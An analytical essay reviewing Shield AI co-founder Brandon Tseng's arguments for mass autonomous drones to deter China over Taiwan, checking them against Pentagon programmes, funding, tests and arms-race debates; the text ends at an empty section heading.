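# Brandon Tseng on deterring China with autonomous weapons, and the arms race in military AI

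## Who Brandon Tseng is, and his first warnings about China (2015–2021)

Brandon Tseng is a former US Navy SEAL officer and the co-founder and president of Shield AI, an American company that makes military drones and the software that flies them. Since 2021 he has argued, in articles, interviews and testimony to Congress, that the United States must field autonomous systems in very large numbers to deter China from going to war.

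Tseng studied mechanical engineering at the US Naval Academy. He told the military news site The War Zone, in *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI's Brandon Tseng*, that he then spent about a year as a Navy officer on the USS Pearl Harbor, an amphibious ship, and six years as a SEAL, with deployments to Afghanistan and the Pacific. In 2015 he founded Shield AI with his older brother Ryan, who had sold a wireless-charging company to Qualcomm, and a third partner, Andrew Reiter. They began with a small quadcopter that could search a building before soldiers went in.

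Tseng (2026), in *Betting on Autonomous Aircraft*, recalls pitching to 30 investors in Silicon Valley in August 2015 and being turned down by all of them. His brother Ryan says in *Shield AI's Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD* (2025), the transcript of a talk at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the founders rejected a $5 million offer because it required them to give up military work. A year later, he says, they took $800,000 from someone who let them continue it.

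The company's main products are now Hivemind, an AI pilot, and the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that takes off and lands vertically, so it needs no runway. By Tseng's count, Hivemind has flown on more than 30 kinds of aircraft, boats and vehicles, many of them made by other manufacturers. In June 2026 Shield AI (2026) announced an Air Force production contract for software to fly the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. By November it was raising money at a valuation of $28.8 billion, according to Shield AI's *Shield to acquire Echodyne in a transaction valued at $5.3 billion* (2026). Tseng sells what he recommends, which doesn't make him wrong but is a good reason to check his claims against evidence from people who don't sell it.

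### AI pilots, jamming and deterrence

Remotely piloted drones like the Predator, which the United States flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, depend on two radio signals. GPS satellites provide the drone's position, and a data link carries video to a pilot on the ground and commands back to the drone. Jamming drowns out one or both signals with noise, so the drone can lose its position, its connection to the pilot, or both. GPS is not hard to jam because its signal is very faint by the time it arrives from orbit. Ryan Tseng told the CSIS audience that people do it with microwave ovens turned inside out.

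An AI pilot is software that flies and manoeuvres the aircraft without that remote human. Brandon Tseng breaks it into three parts, perception, cognition and action. Cameras and other sensors feed a program that builds a map and estimates the aircraft's place on it. A second layer works out what to do next given the mission, whether that is searching a house or hunting for a radar, and a third moves the controls. All the computing happens on board, so there is no link for an enemy to cut. It also frees up people: one operator can oversee many aircraft. Tseng told The War Zone in 2024 that one person could command "a hundred, a thousand, maybe ten thousand" of them, although the swarm he was about to deliver consisted of four. (An AI pilot need not be an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon has a separate policy on those, Directive 3000.09.)

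Tseng traces his interest in the problem to Syria. In Booz Allen's *Shield AI's Brandon Tseng Discusses AI-Powered Autonomy at Tactical Edge*, he recalls learning that jamming there was grounding Predators and their larger successors, Reapers. He says he realised that software written for quadcopters inside concrete buildings, where GPS also doesn't reach, might solve the same problem for bigger aircraft.

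His argument also depends on deterrence, which takes two forms. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain. US planners have in mind Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. The United States arms the island and leaves open whether it would fight for it, which makes Taiwan the most likely place for a war between the two countries to start. An invasion fleet would have to cross a strait roughly 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. China's leaders would be deterred by denial if they expected the fleet to be sunk on the way, and by punishment if they expected to take the island but lose more than they gained, for example through sanctions or a blockade of their trade. Large numbers of cheap drones that can find and hit ships are mainly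 a means of denial.

### The article of March 2021

In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel Congress had created, warned in its final report that the country was unprepared for the AI era. Tseng responded a day later in *Defense Department Must Invest in the Right Kind of AI* (2021). He had met the commission's writers, and he agreed with them, but he thought "AI" was too broad a heading. He argued that the military had chosen easy, low-risk uses and neglected the ones that would matter against China or Russia.

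Tseng argued that nearly all US drones, including many that the military calls autonomous, follow GPS waypoints and rely on long-lasting radio links for decisions. A peer adversary, meaning one with comparable technology, will jam both, turning the drones into "cannon-fodder". In his view, the adversary already knows this and does not fear the drones, so a strategy of "deterrence through strength" that rests on them will fail. His remedy was software that lets groups of drones work together without GPS or communications. He wanted the Pentagon to make this a minimum requirement and to end its drones' reliance on both by the end of 2023, a goal he called "daunting but achievable".

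Tseng wanted the Pentagon to reallocate the money it already had, not get a bigger budget. He cited reports that the United States had spent almost three times as much on its military as China in 2019, and argued that it was losing its lead anyway.

The jamming premise has held up very well. Russia invaded Ukraine eleven months later, and its jamming degraded American GPS-guided shells and bombs as well as drones. Ryan Tseng told CSIS that the first aircraft Shield AI sent failed because they weren't ready for electronic warfare, so a year after the article, Brandon Tseng's own company was shipping aircraft vulnerable to the jamming he had warned about. The company returned in 2024 with a V-BAT that was supposed to switch to other navigation at 200 feet, where the Ukrainians expected GPS to drop out. GPS dropped out at about two feet, and the aircraft flew 60 kilometres in the wrong direction.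 Engineers changed the software within a day. By June 2025, Ryan Tseng said, V-BATs had flown more than 170 sorties there without GPS at any point, and one of them had located a Russian air-defence system that the Ukrainians then destroyed.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Tseng cited self-driving cars as proof that industry had already solved the problem, and asked for drones with "level 5" autonomy, the highest level on the carmakers' scale, at which a vehicle can drive itself anywhere in any conditions. Nobody sold such a car in 2021. Existing driverless taxis operated only in districts their makers had mapped in detail, and they did not have to operate under fire.

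Tseng also moves too quickly from drones to deterrence. Drones that fail under jamming add nothing to deterrence, but the United States also has submarines, long-range missiles and nuclear weapons, and Tseng gives no evidence that Beijing's estimate of its chances depended on the drones. He cites Russia's seizure of Crimea, the crackdown in Hong Kong and China's island-building in the South China Sea as examples of what happens when respect for American technology fades, but it is unclear how drones would have prevented any of them.

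### What became of the deadline

The Pentagon missed it by years, and seems never to have adopted it. Two months after the article, *Defense Navigation Capabilities* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described a plan to keep GPS at the core of military navigation, with other methods as a complement or backup. GAO's *GPS Alternatives* (2022) found that the Pentagon's navigation council had no objectives or measures for its work on the alternatives. GAO recommended that it set some, and still listed that recommendation as open as of August 2026.

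Much of the effort went into toughening GPS itself, with a stronger encrypted signal and antennas that resist jamming. This was reasonable, but it was the opposite of what Tseng asked for. In September 2025 a new military receiver finished testing aboard the Gray Eagle, an Army drone, according to the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E.

A test in Alaska in June 2025, eighteen months after his date, gives the best picture of where things stood. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, had two American companies fly long-range attack drones while it jammed them. C4ISRNet (2025) had a reporter there. One drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill, and the other flew past its target and burned. Both companies' drones got closer by the end of the four days, but neither did well under jamming. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said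 the country did not have what it would need for a war tomorrow.

It was slow partly because of bureaucracy and partly because autonomy solves only half of the problem. In *Navigating Without GPS* (Belfer Center, 2026), Catherine Mignone explains that the more autonomous a drone is, the less it needs its radio link and the more it needs its exact position, because no human is there to notice that it has drifted. There are substitutes for GPS, some dating from the cruise missiles of the 1980s, but each has limits. Matching camera images to a stored map fails under cloud, and matching the height of the ground fails where the ground is flat. Magnetic navigation needs a finer map of the Earth's field than anyone has published. Inertial sensors always work, but their errors grow with time. Ryan Tseng also says that a camera pointed at the ground works in only about one of the eight main conditions,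 and that it doesn't work at night or over the ocean. This matters a good deal for Taiwan, since a drone over the strait has only water beneath it. The V-BAT's record in Ukraine doesn't establish whether it could navigate there.

Mignone proposes layering several methods so that each takes over when another fails. She finds that American programmes still don't require this. Her examples include the Air Force's contract with Shield AI, which specifies the autonomy software but not how the aircraft should navigate without GPS.

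In 2026 the Pentagon held two rounds of a contest for cheap, small attack drones under its Drone Dominance programme. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* reports that resistance to jamming and to loss of satellite navigation was a core requirement of the second round, while autonomy was an optional advantage. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first round, while all 11 long-range designs reached 15 kilometres in the second. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

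The top drone in the first round can trail a fibre-optic cable back to its operator, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Nobody can jam the cable, so a human can fly the drone without an AI pilot, though the length of the spool limits its range. One of the second round's winners is closer to Tseng's answer, because its operator picks a target and the drone flies itself there, as Terrill (2026) describes in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*. In 2021 Tseng treated full autonomy as the only solution to jamming, but a cable also works over short distances.

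### China as Tesla

*Tesla Shows Us The Risks When Dominant Incumbents Fail To Be Bold*, Tseng's second article of 2021, appeared in Defense News that December. In it, he compared China to Tesla and Netflix, and the United States to General Motors and Blockbuster. GM had the money, staff and experience, but it kept making good versions of the same products while Tesla, a newcomer, became a trillion-dollar company within a decade. Tseng wrote that the Pentagon was doing the same as GM with aircraft carriers, tanks and helicopters.

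From this he concluded that any weapon that wouldn't make a real difference in a war against China should be cut, and the money spent on something that would. To be worth keeping, a weapon had to work within range of the enemy's weapons, do without GPS or communications, and shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. He doubted the value of 60 more slow warships, new armoured vehicles and a lighter machine gun for infantry, among other things. He quoted Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, as saying that China would reach parity in 2027, and concluded that without bold action China would be ahead in 2028.

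The comparison is fair as a complaint about speed. The Alaska test and the auditors' open recommendation are what one would expect of an organisation that changes slowly. The comparison works less well for spending, because Tseng doesn't say how much his cuts would free up, and his rule ignores everything the US military does besides preparing to fight China. China also isn't much like a start-up, because it is large enough to outproduce the United States even if it moves slowly. Tseng himself told War on the Rocks in 2026 that China has two to three times the industrial capacity of the United States and had installed nearly ten times as many industrial robots in 2024.

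Tesla had also "dethroned" the old carmakers only in stock market value. It delivered fewer than a million cars in 2021, against about six million for GM. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, and in Tesla's case those were only partly about cars. Fortune (2025) described Elon Musk spending 2024 persuading investors to see Tesla as an AI company that happened to own a car business. Military strength has no equivalent market value. "Parity" reduces ships, missiles, training, geography and allies to one number, and Tseng's forecast of parity in 2027 and falling behind in 2028 assumes that this number changes at a steady rate.

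The most serious problem with the analogy is that carmakers compete for the same customers, so one company's gain tends to be another's loss, and coming second costs money. Deterrence works if China's leaders decide against attacking across the Taiwan Strait whenever they consider it, and the United States needn't be ahead of China in general for that to happen. A weaker defender can deter a stronger attacker if crossing water under fire is hard enough. A country can also lead the world in military technology and fail to deter an attack on a particular island, because its forces are too far away or the attacker doubts that it will fight. And both sides can succeed at once by deterring each other for decades, while GM and Tesla can't both win the same customers. If Tseng had asked what would make an invasion fail, he might have arrived at many of the same drones, and he would not have needed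 to claim that America must stay in front.

### The forecast for 2035

Both articles drew on a prediction from the company's first year. In 2024 Tseng told S&P Global and The War Zone that he had asked himself in 2015 what the military of 2035 would look like, and had concluded that AI *should* be piloting and commanding every military asset by then. In his 2026 interview with War on the Rocks, this had become a belief that autonomous systems *would* be ubiquitous in defence by 2035, with swarms of robots on the battlefield and AI flying or driving everything. Only the second version can turn out false, because the first is a recommendation. Tseng now thinks the second will turn out false, and has moved the date to 2040–2045.

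To his credit, he volunteered this when the interviewer asked what he had got wrong. He says he underestimated how long it would take to win over procurement officials and investors. That is surely part of the reason, since the office that ran the Alaska test had found no military service willing to take the drones on. But he leaves out the engineering. His brother said the year before that the main thing holding swarms back had been working out an aircraft's position without GPS. The Alaska drones did badly under jamming, even though the Pentagon had needed only seven months to put their makers on contract for prototypes.

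The new date is also hard to reconcile with the earlier warning. If China catches up in 2027 and pulls ahead in 2028, a force that uses autonomy everywhere would arrive at least twelve years late. For most of that time, the Pentagon would have to deter an attack on Taiwan with whatever partly autonomous drones it can buy quickly, along with many of the ships and aircraft that Tseng wanted to cut.

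## The race argument before Congress (2023–2024)

In December 2023, senators invited Tseng to a closed forum on AI and national security. He had compared the Pentagon to General Motors in 2021, but this time he used the atomic bomb as his comparison. In written statements to the forum and, in September 2024, to the House Armed Services Committee, he argued that the United States is in a race with China.

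### The Senate statement

The argument in Tseng (2023), *Brandon Tseng’s statement for U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum*, runs roughly like this:

1. AI pilots in large numbers will be "the greatest military deterrent of our generation", with effects unseen since nuclear weapons arrived.
2. China is developing military AI quickly.
3. As with the atomic bomb, the United States cannot afford to lose the race, because if it does it will fail to deter its enemies.
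4. So it has to move faster than China, and stop spending on anything that would neither deter a comparable power nor help defeat one.

To support the deterrence claim, Tseng lists what Shield AI's software had done by then. It had flown F-16s in combat scenarios, flown V-BATs in teams, and guided quadcopters that he credits with saving soldiers' lives. The F-16 was a modified test aircraft with safety pilots on board. These are real achievements, but they show only that the software can fly. A quadcopter that searches a house before soldiers go in can save their lives without affecting China's decisions about war, and Tseng does not address how Chinese leaders weigh American drones in those decisions.

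His evidence on China is better, though thin. He quotes Xi Jinping's pledge to reach "world-leading levels" in AI by 2030, a target from a 2017 government plan that covers AI in general, including medicine and city management. He also quotes a Chinese military view that AI will change war as much as mechanisation did, but doesn't name a source. His claim that Chinese media compare their country's AI pilots with Shield AI's is plausible. In March 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had pitted a small AI-flown drone against one flown by a human on the ground, and that the AI had won in about 90 seconds.

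For the claim that America can't afford to lose, he gives only the comparison with the bomb.

Tseng wanted Congress to exempt military AI from rules written for consumer products, as President Biden's executive order of that October had partly done. He also asked for stable funding, and for the Pentagon to budget for autonomy software from the start of a programme, as it does for engines. Most programmes, he wrote, paid for hardware and treated software as an afterthought.

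The software request is the most persuasive. A manufacturer that wins a contract for a whole aircraft has a strong incentive to use its own software, even if someone else's is better. The request also helps Shield AI most, since the company sells software for aircraft that others build. The exemption is harder to judge. A rule meant for chatbots may make little sense for a fighter jet, and the Pentagon already has Directive 3000.09. But the Pentagon wrote that directive and can change it without asking Congress, so a broad exemption would leave the military to oversee itself.

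Tseng also doubted the Pentagon's claim that it was spending $4 billion on AI. He wrote that he could see almost no "programs of record" (programmes with an established place in the budget) that were built on AI and meant to deter anyone, and he questioned where the money was going. He had a point, because GAO had found in 2022 that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI projects was incomplete. Even if the $4 billion figure was right, it was about half a percent of the defence budget.

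### The House statement

In *Brandon Tseng’s Statement for U.S. House Armed Services Committee*, Tseng (2024) went further, saying that air superiority, which he called America's most important conventional deterrent, "has been eliminated". He attributed this to Russia, China and Iran jamming the signals that drones need, and to surface-to-air missiles spreading widely enough to stop crewed jets.

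This fear is reasonable in China's case. Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* describes China's aviation force, the largest in Asia, and its extensive network of overlapping air defences. Neither side has controlled the air over the front in Ukraine. But Tseng did not limit his claim, and he named Iran. Nine months later, in June 2025, piloted Israeli jets were operating over Tehran within days of the start of a war, and American B-2 bombers, also piloted, struck Iran's nuclear sites and returned without loss.

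Tseng told the committee that an adversary with a $25 billion budget could "decimate" a military with an $800 billion budget if the adversary used cheap drones and autonomy well and the larger military had neither. He cited no source, war game or calculation. No real military matches the larger one in his example, because only the United States spends that much, and it has thousands of drones.

Ukraine is the nearest thing to a real test of Tseng's argument. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending, estimated that Russia spent about $149 billion in 2024 and Ukraine about $65 billion. That ratio is a little over two to one, compared with 32 to one in Tseng's example, and Ukraine also had a great deal of Western aid. Ukraine's drones have helped it hold most of its line, but they haven't destroyed the Russian army. It has done better at sea, where it used sea drones and missiles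 to drive Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea despite having almost no warships. This supports a smaller claim than Tseng's, that cheap weapons can stop a much richer navy from using waters near the defender's coast, and that might be enough for Taiwan.

He also overstates what his own product can do. He writes that the V-BAT does the same mission as aircraft costing $40 million and $100 million. That may often be true for finding and watching targets. But he also says a 120-pound drone can have the same effects as a 10,000-pound one, and a drone of the larger size, such as the Reaper, can carry more than a ton of weapons.

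### Buying by problem

Most of the House statement is about how the Pentagon buys things. The military writes a requirement, such as a speed or a range, and companies compete to meet it only after officials have reviewed it at many levels and found money for it. Tseng says this takes between three and 20 years and mostly yields "faster horses", a phrase from a remark he attributes to Henry Ford, though there is no good evidence that Ford said it. His better example is SpaceX. He says nobody at NASA wrote a requirement for a rocket that lands, probably because nobody there thought it was possible or affordable.

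Under his alternative, soldiers would describe a problem in as much detail as they could, companies would propose any solution they liked, and funding would go to the solution that worked. He wanted a single command, new or existing, to run this process outside the existing requirements system (JCIDS) and be accountable for the number and percentage of problems it solved. Within three years, he wanted that command to control a quarter of all spending on research, acquisition, and operations and maintenance.

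That is a large share, since a quarter of procurement and research alone would be about $122 billion at the levels in *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill. Requirements can also be useful, for instance when they ensure that a new radio works with the old ones. A command rated by how many problems it solved would also have a reason to pick easy ones. Still, the Pentagon has moved in Tseng's direction. In August 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the end of the JCIDS requirements process and told the military's requirements council to rank operational problems instead.

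Tseng's other recommendation was cheaper and perhaps more useful. He wanted every major unit to practise at least two full missions under jamming before deploying, with a report within 30 days on which weapons, sensors and command systems had survived. Congress could have used these reports to check his claims.

### Replicator

By the time Tseng spoke to the Senate, the Biden administration had acted on a version of his argument. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years. They were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose. Hicks said they would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. She wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression each morning and conclude that "today is not the day".

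Replicator was much more modest than Tseng wanted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), officials meant the drones to supplement expensive weapons, not replace them. The programme cost about $1 billion over two years. When Tseng complained to the Senate about the lack of AI programmes aimed at deterrence, he didn't mention Replicator, although Hicks had announced it three months before. In fairness, it had no established budget line, and the Pentagon kept most of the details secret.

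*Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), an insiders' history of the programme, describes how hard it was to find even that sum. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so officials had to get permission to move unused money from other accounts. This is better evidence for Tseng's request for stable funding than anything in his own statements.

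Replicator seems to have missed its August 2025 deadline. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had run the drone effort until earlier that summer, said his team had helped supply "hundreds" of drones, with thousands more on contract. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hicks and Sherman write that the programme was on track when they left office in January 2025, and that they can't say whether it met its goal but it may have done so since. The Congressional Research Service also asks whether the drones have the range for the Pacific and can cope with its weather.

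The Trump administration moved the programme to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. DAWG received $225.9 million for 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass a spending bill in the Senate without the other party's votes.

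Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down a $53.6 billion request for the Pentagon's drone drive. The request includes $16.9 billion to buy drones, $14.4 billion to defend against them, and $13.5 billion to supply forces under attack. "Collaborative autonomy", the software that lets drones work together, would get $4.5 billion, or about 8%. Tseng had told the House that autonomy software mattered more than stealth or GPS satellites.

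The money didn't come. In August, Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) noted that none of the spending bills in Congress relied on reconciliation. After the Democrats' gains in the November midterms, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) judged a reconciliation bill unlikely, and *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reported that Republicans had lost hope of passing one by 19 November. That left $1 billion for DAWG in the House Appropriations Committee's bill, while senators proposed an additional $3 billion. Even the House figure is more than four times what DAWG got for 2026.

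The senators had objected to the funding method all along. The Senate Appropriations Committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that drones and other priorities need predictable yearly increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash" are not enough on their own. Almost a year after the 2025 reconciliation law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of its money from that law. So the administration had adopted Tseng's sense of urgency but relied on the least stable type of funding for 98% of the request.

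Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if reconciliation failed, the Pentagon would consider giving up some expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). The idea resembles one in Tseng's 2021 articles. In July, Hegseth set up a drone office that took authority from the military services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which still needs legislation. Its target date is October 2027, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

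### Is there an arms race?

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. The usual sign is abnormal growth in military spending, and Scharre saw no such growth in spending on AI. One outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at about $5 billion in 2020, less than 1% of its budget. He added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like computers than battleships.

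Scharre worried about a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel less safe and arm in response. If each side fears that the other will field AI weapons first, each may cut testing short, leaving both with weapons they can't rely on. This doesn't require much spending, because skipping tests costs little.

In his Senate statement, Tseng says he wants the military to validate autonomous strikes with "the utmost certainty and precision", but also that the country needed to be speeding up "yesterday". He doesn't say which should take priority when a weapon fails a test shortly before it is due. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, by about half. He said this would save money and reduce bureaucracy, so the arms race may not have caused the cut, but the office now has fewer people to object when a programme is rushed.

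In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examines a different race, to build AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything. He finds little evidence that China's government was in that race, and warns that American talk of one could help start it. A country can be ahead in one of these races and behind in the other, but Tseng blurs them when he uses Xi's pledge about AI in general as evidence about AI pilots.

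The Belfer Center's report on Taiwan applies the security dilemma to drones. It predicts that Replicator will push China to build more autonomous weapons and more defences against them, and that an arms race could favour Beijing, which has more industrial capacity and lower costs. Yet it concludes that the United States needs these weapons to help defend Taiwan. On that view, they are worth buying even though they will provoke China, provided they make an invasion likely enough to fail.

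Chinese reactions to Replicator are consistent with either side's theory, that autonomous weapons deter China or that they provoke it. Hicks and Sherman report that Chinese commentary dismissed Replicator as "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Then, around its first anniversary, state television ran a half-hour special on the "conspiracy" behind it. They think they had touched a nerve. They may be right, but China would have to notice Replicator before being either deterred or provoked by it, so the special doesn't show which happened.

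Scharre's point about spending has held up less well than his point about safety. If Congress had approved the 2027 request, the growth would clearly have been abnormal. The other half of the definition is less clearly met, since Hegseth presented his new command largely as a lesson from Ukraine. The fairest description of late 2026 is that the administration tried to raise drone spending at the pace of an arms race but couldn't get the money.

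### China's build-up

People who find this debate academic are right that China is arming, whatever anyone calls it. The Belfer Center notes that China has built the world's largest navy by number of ships and has stepped up military activity around Taiwan since August 2022, including rehearsals for a blockade. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat jets and very large underwater drones. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), found 2,857 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024.

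China's lead is clearest in manufacturing. According to Hicks and Sherman, the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, so the Pentagon had to work around a Chinese supply chain to get drones for its own troops.

Evidence on the quality of China's military software is much weaker. Parades and contract notices don't show whether a system works, such as whether a drone can find its target under jamming. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), an earlier study from the same Georgetown centre, found that Chinese defence experts worried about poor data and whether they could trust AI in combat. Tseng's claim that China is moving fast is therefore well supported for hardware but mostly a guess for AI pilots, which he sells.

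### The atomic bomb

The history of the bomb makes it an awkward comparison. The United States began its programme for fear that Germany would build one first, but by 1942 Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, and the Americans found this out only in late 1944. China is obviously building drones, but the American mistake is still a good reason to check what a rival is doing before treating a race as a fact.

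The weapons also differ in almost every relevant way. In 1945 the United States had a handful of bombs, made in secret from material that nobody else could produce. Each could destroy a city, and there was no defence against them. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* describes a Pentagon plan for small attack drones that starts with 30,000 at $5,000 each and moves to 150,000 at $2,300 each. No single drone is decisive, and defences improve quickly. The Belfer Center reports that drones in Ukraine became less effective from late summer 2024 as jamming and other countermeasures improved.

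Drones are also easy to copy, because the enemy can recover downed ones. In 2025 the Pentagon unveiled LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. Tseng's best defence of his analogy would be that the airframe is easy to copy but good autonomy software is scarce, as bomb material once was. This argument is stronger for the next few years than for the long run, because the Belfer Center expects fully autonomous weapons fit for defending Taiwan to take at least five years, and an early lead in software is hard to keep when both sides have skilled engineers and access to published research.

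Coming second in the race for the atomic bomb was not fatal to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, and went on to deter the United States for four decades. Nuclear weapons deter by punishment, and a state that can destroy a few of its enemy's cities doesn't need to be ahead. Drones in the Taiwan Strait would deter mainly by denial, which depends on whether enough of them get through to stop a fleet and whether the defender can replace the ones it loses.

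Aircraft production in the same war is a closer comparison. The United States built about 300,000 military aircraft during the Second World War, far more than Germany or Japan, and could replace its losses when they couldn't. China now has that manufacturing advantage in small drones.

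## Taiwan and the million-drone army (2025–2026)

In a 2026 Masters of Scale podcast interview, *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, Tseng said that "millions of drones" would take over the deterrent role that aircraft carriers play now. To warn a government against starting a war, the United States often sends a carrier and its escorts to sit off the coast. Tseng argues that this warning has become less effective because America's adversaries have built anti-ship missiles that outrange the carrier group.

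He is right about the ranges. Jets from an American carrier can strike targets roughly 1,000 kilometres away without refuelling, while China's DF-26 missile has a range of about 4,000 kilometres. China would still have to find a moving ship, track it and get a missile past its escorts, and no one has ever done that to a carrier in war. But an admiral would have to think hard before taking a carrier near Taiwan.

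But a carrier also brings its aircraft across an ocean, which most drones can't cross on their own. A million drones stored in Texas would do little to deter China. They would have to be on Taiwan, or on ships and islands near it, before a war started, and China could try to destroy them there. The Belfer Center wants US commanders to decide in their war plans where to store the weapons or how to get them there after a war starts. Tseng doesn't discuss this problem in the interview.

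### What a million drones would cost

Tseng expects every modern military to "proclaim" a million-drone force within five years. Proclaiming one is easy, and two countries had more or less done it before he spoke. Ukraine's president promised a million drones for 2024, and Ukrainian factories beat the target. In November 2025 the US Army's secretary said the Army aimed to buy at least a million within two or three years. Tseng is more likely to be wrong that every modern military will follow. Taiwan has as much reason as anyone to want a million drones, but the largest plan its government put forward in 2026 was for about 200,000 by the end of 2031.

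Tseng's best example is the price of the 40 American Predators and Reapers that he says enemies have shot down since October 2023, 26 of them in Yemen and 14 in the war with Iran. He says each cost about $40 million. The total of $1.6 billion would buy 1,600 V-BATs at his price of about $1 million each.

The details are imprecise. The Air Force retired the Predator in 2018, so nearly all of these must have been Reapers, which news reports usually price at about $30 million. In August Tseng told War on the Rocks that the number lost was roughly 50 and that the V-BAT did the Predator's missions at "10 times better overall cost", although the two prices he gave differ by a factor of 40. The lower figure is easier to believe, because a V-BAT stays up for 12 or 13 hours, about half as long as a Reaper, so watching the same place takes more of them. Even a tenfold saving would be a strong reason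 to stop sending Reapers where they can be shot down.

But most drones in a million-drone force would have to be far cheaper than the V-BAT. A million V-BATs would cost $1 trillion, about what the United States spends on its military in a year.

In June 2026 Taiwan's Cabinet asked for NT$210 billion ($6.6 billion) to buy 208,200 coastal attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). That averages about $31,000 per drone or boat, though an attack drone probably costs less than that and a boat more.

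| Type | Price each | Cost of a million | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-BAT | about $1 million | $1 trillion | flies for 12 hours or more |
| Average in Taiwan's June 2026 plan | about $31,000 | $31 billion | mostly for use near the coast |
| Pentagon's small attack drones | $5,000, falling to $2,300 | $5 billion, falling to $2.3 billion | 10 to 15 km in the 2026 trials |

Almost any country could afford a million of the cheapest drones, but their range is only about a ninth of the Taiwan Strait's width at its narrowest point. An invasion fleet would be out of reach for most of the crossing, though the drones could still do a lot of damage when ships slow down near the beaches to unload. That job is useful but very different from a carrier's. Because of their short range, the drones would also have to be on Taiwan already, with people there to launch them.

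A million drones is also fewer than it sounds. A small attack drone is destroyed when it hits something, so it is more like an artillery shell than an aircraft. By early 2025 Ukraine was building about 200,000 of them a month, and at that rate a million would last five months. Drones also go out of date in storage as each side changes its jamming and the other adapts. After the first weeks of a war, a country's monthly production therefore matters more than the total it has announced.

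### China and the 100 million drones

China is strongest in monthly output. Tseng told Masters of Scale that the United States still leads in AI, autonomy and software, but that being first matters less than the rate of innovation, and that China is "iterating much faster". He admitted that China's progress is hard to judge because the country is secretive. He said some of his evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check it.

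This forecast is milder than his earlier one. In 2021 he warned that China would be ahead in 2028. With two years to go, he says only that China could overtake the United States "at some point", which is much harder to prove wrong.

Tseng's account of Shield AI's progress also makes an American software lead look fragile. He says two engineers can now build an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone in under two weeks, a job that took 150 engineers 18 months four years ago. The labor savings come partly from tools that Shield AI built and China doesn't have. But if one company could reduce the labor more than a thousandfold in four years, Chinese engineers may not need long to do the same.

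Tseng then imagined China announcing an army of 100 million AI-powered drones. He said this would "terrify" the United States and that he wouldn't put it past China. At the Pentagon's target price of $2,300 per drone, such a force would cost $230 billion, not far below China's official annual defence budget. China could probably afford that over a decade, but it would have to carry small drones across the strait on ships that Taiwan would be trying to sink.

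The scenario also weakens his argument. If a Chinese announcement of millions of drones would terrify Washington, an American one might terrify Beijing. This is the security dilemma again, though Tseng doesn't seem to notice that he has described it. The cheapest drones may be the least provocative. A drone with a range of 15 kilometres, launched from a Taiwanese beach, threatens an invasion fleet but can't reach the Chinese mainland. Longer-range drones are more useful to the US military because they can be launched from farther away, but China also has more reason to fear them.

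### Would drones have stopped Putin?

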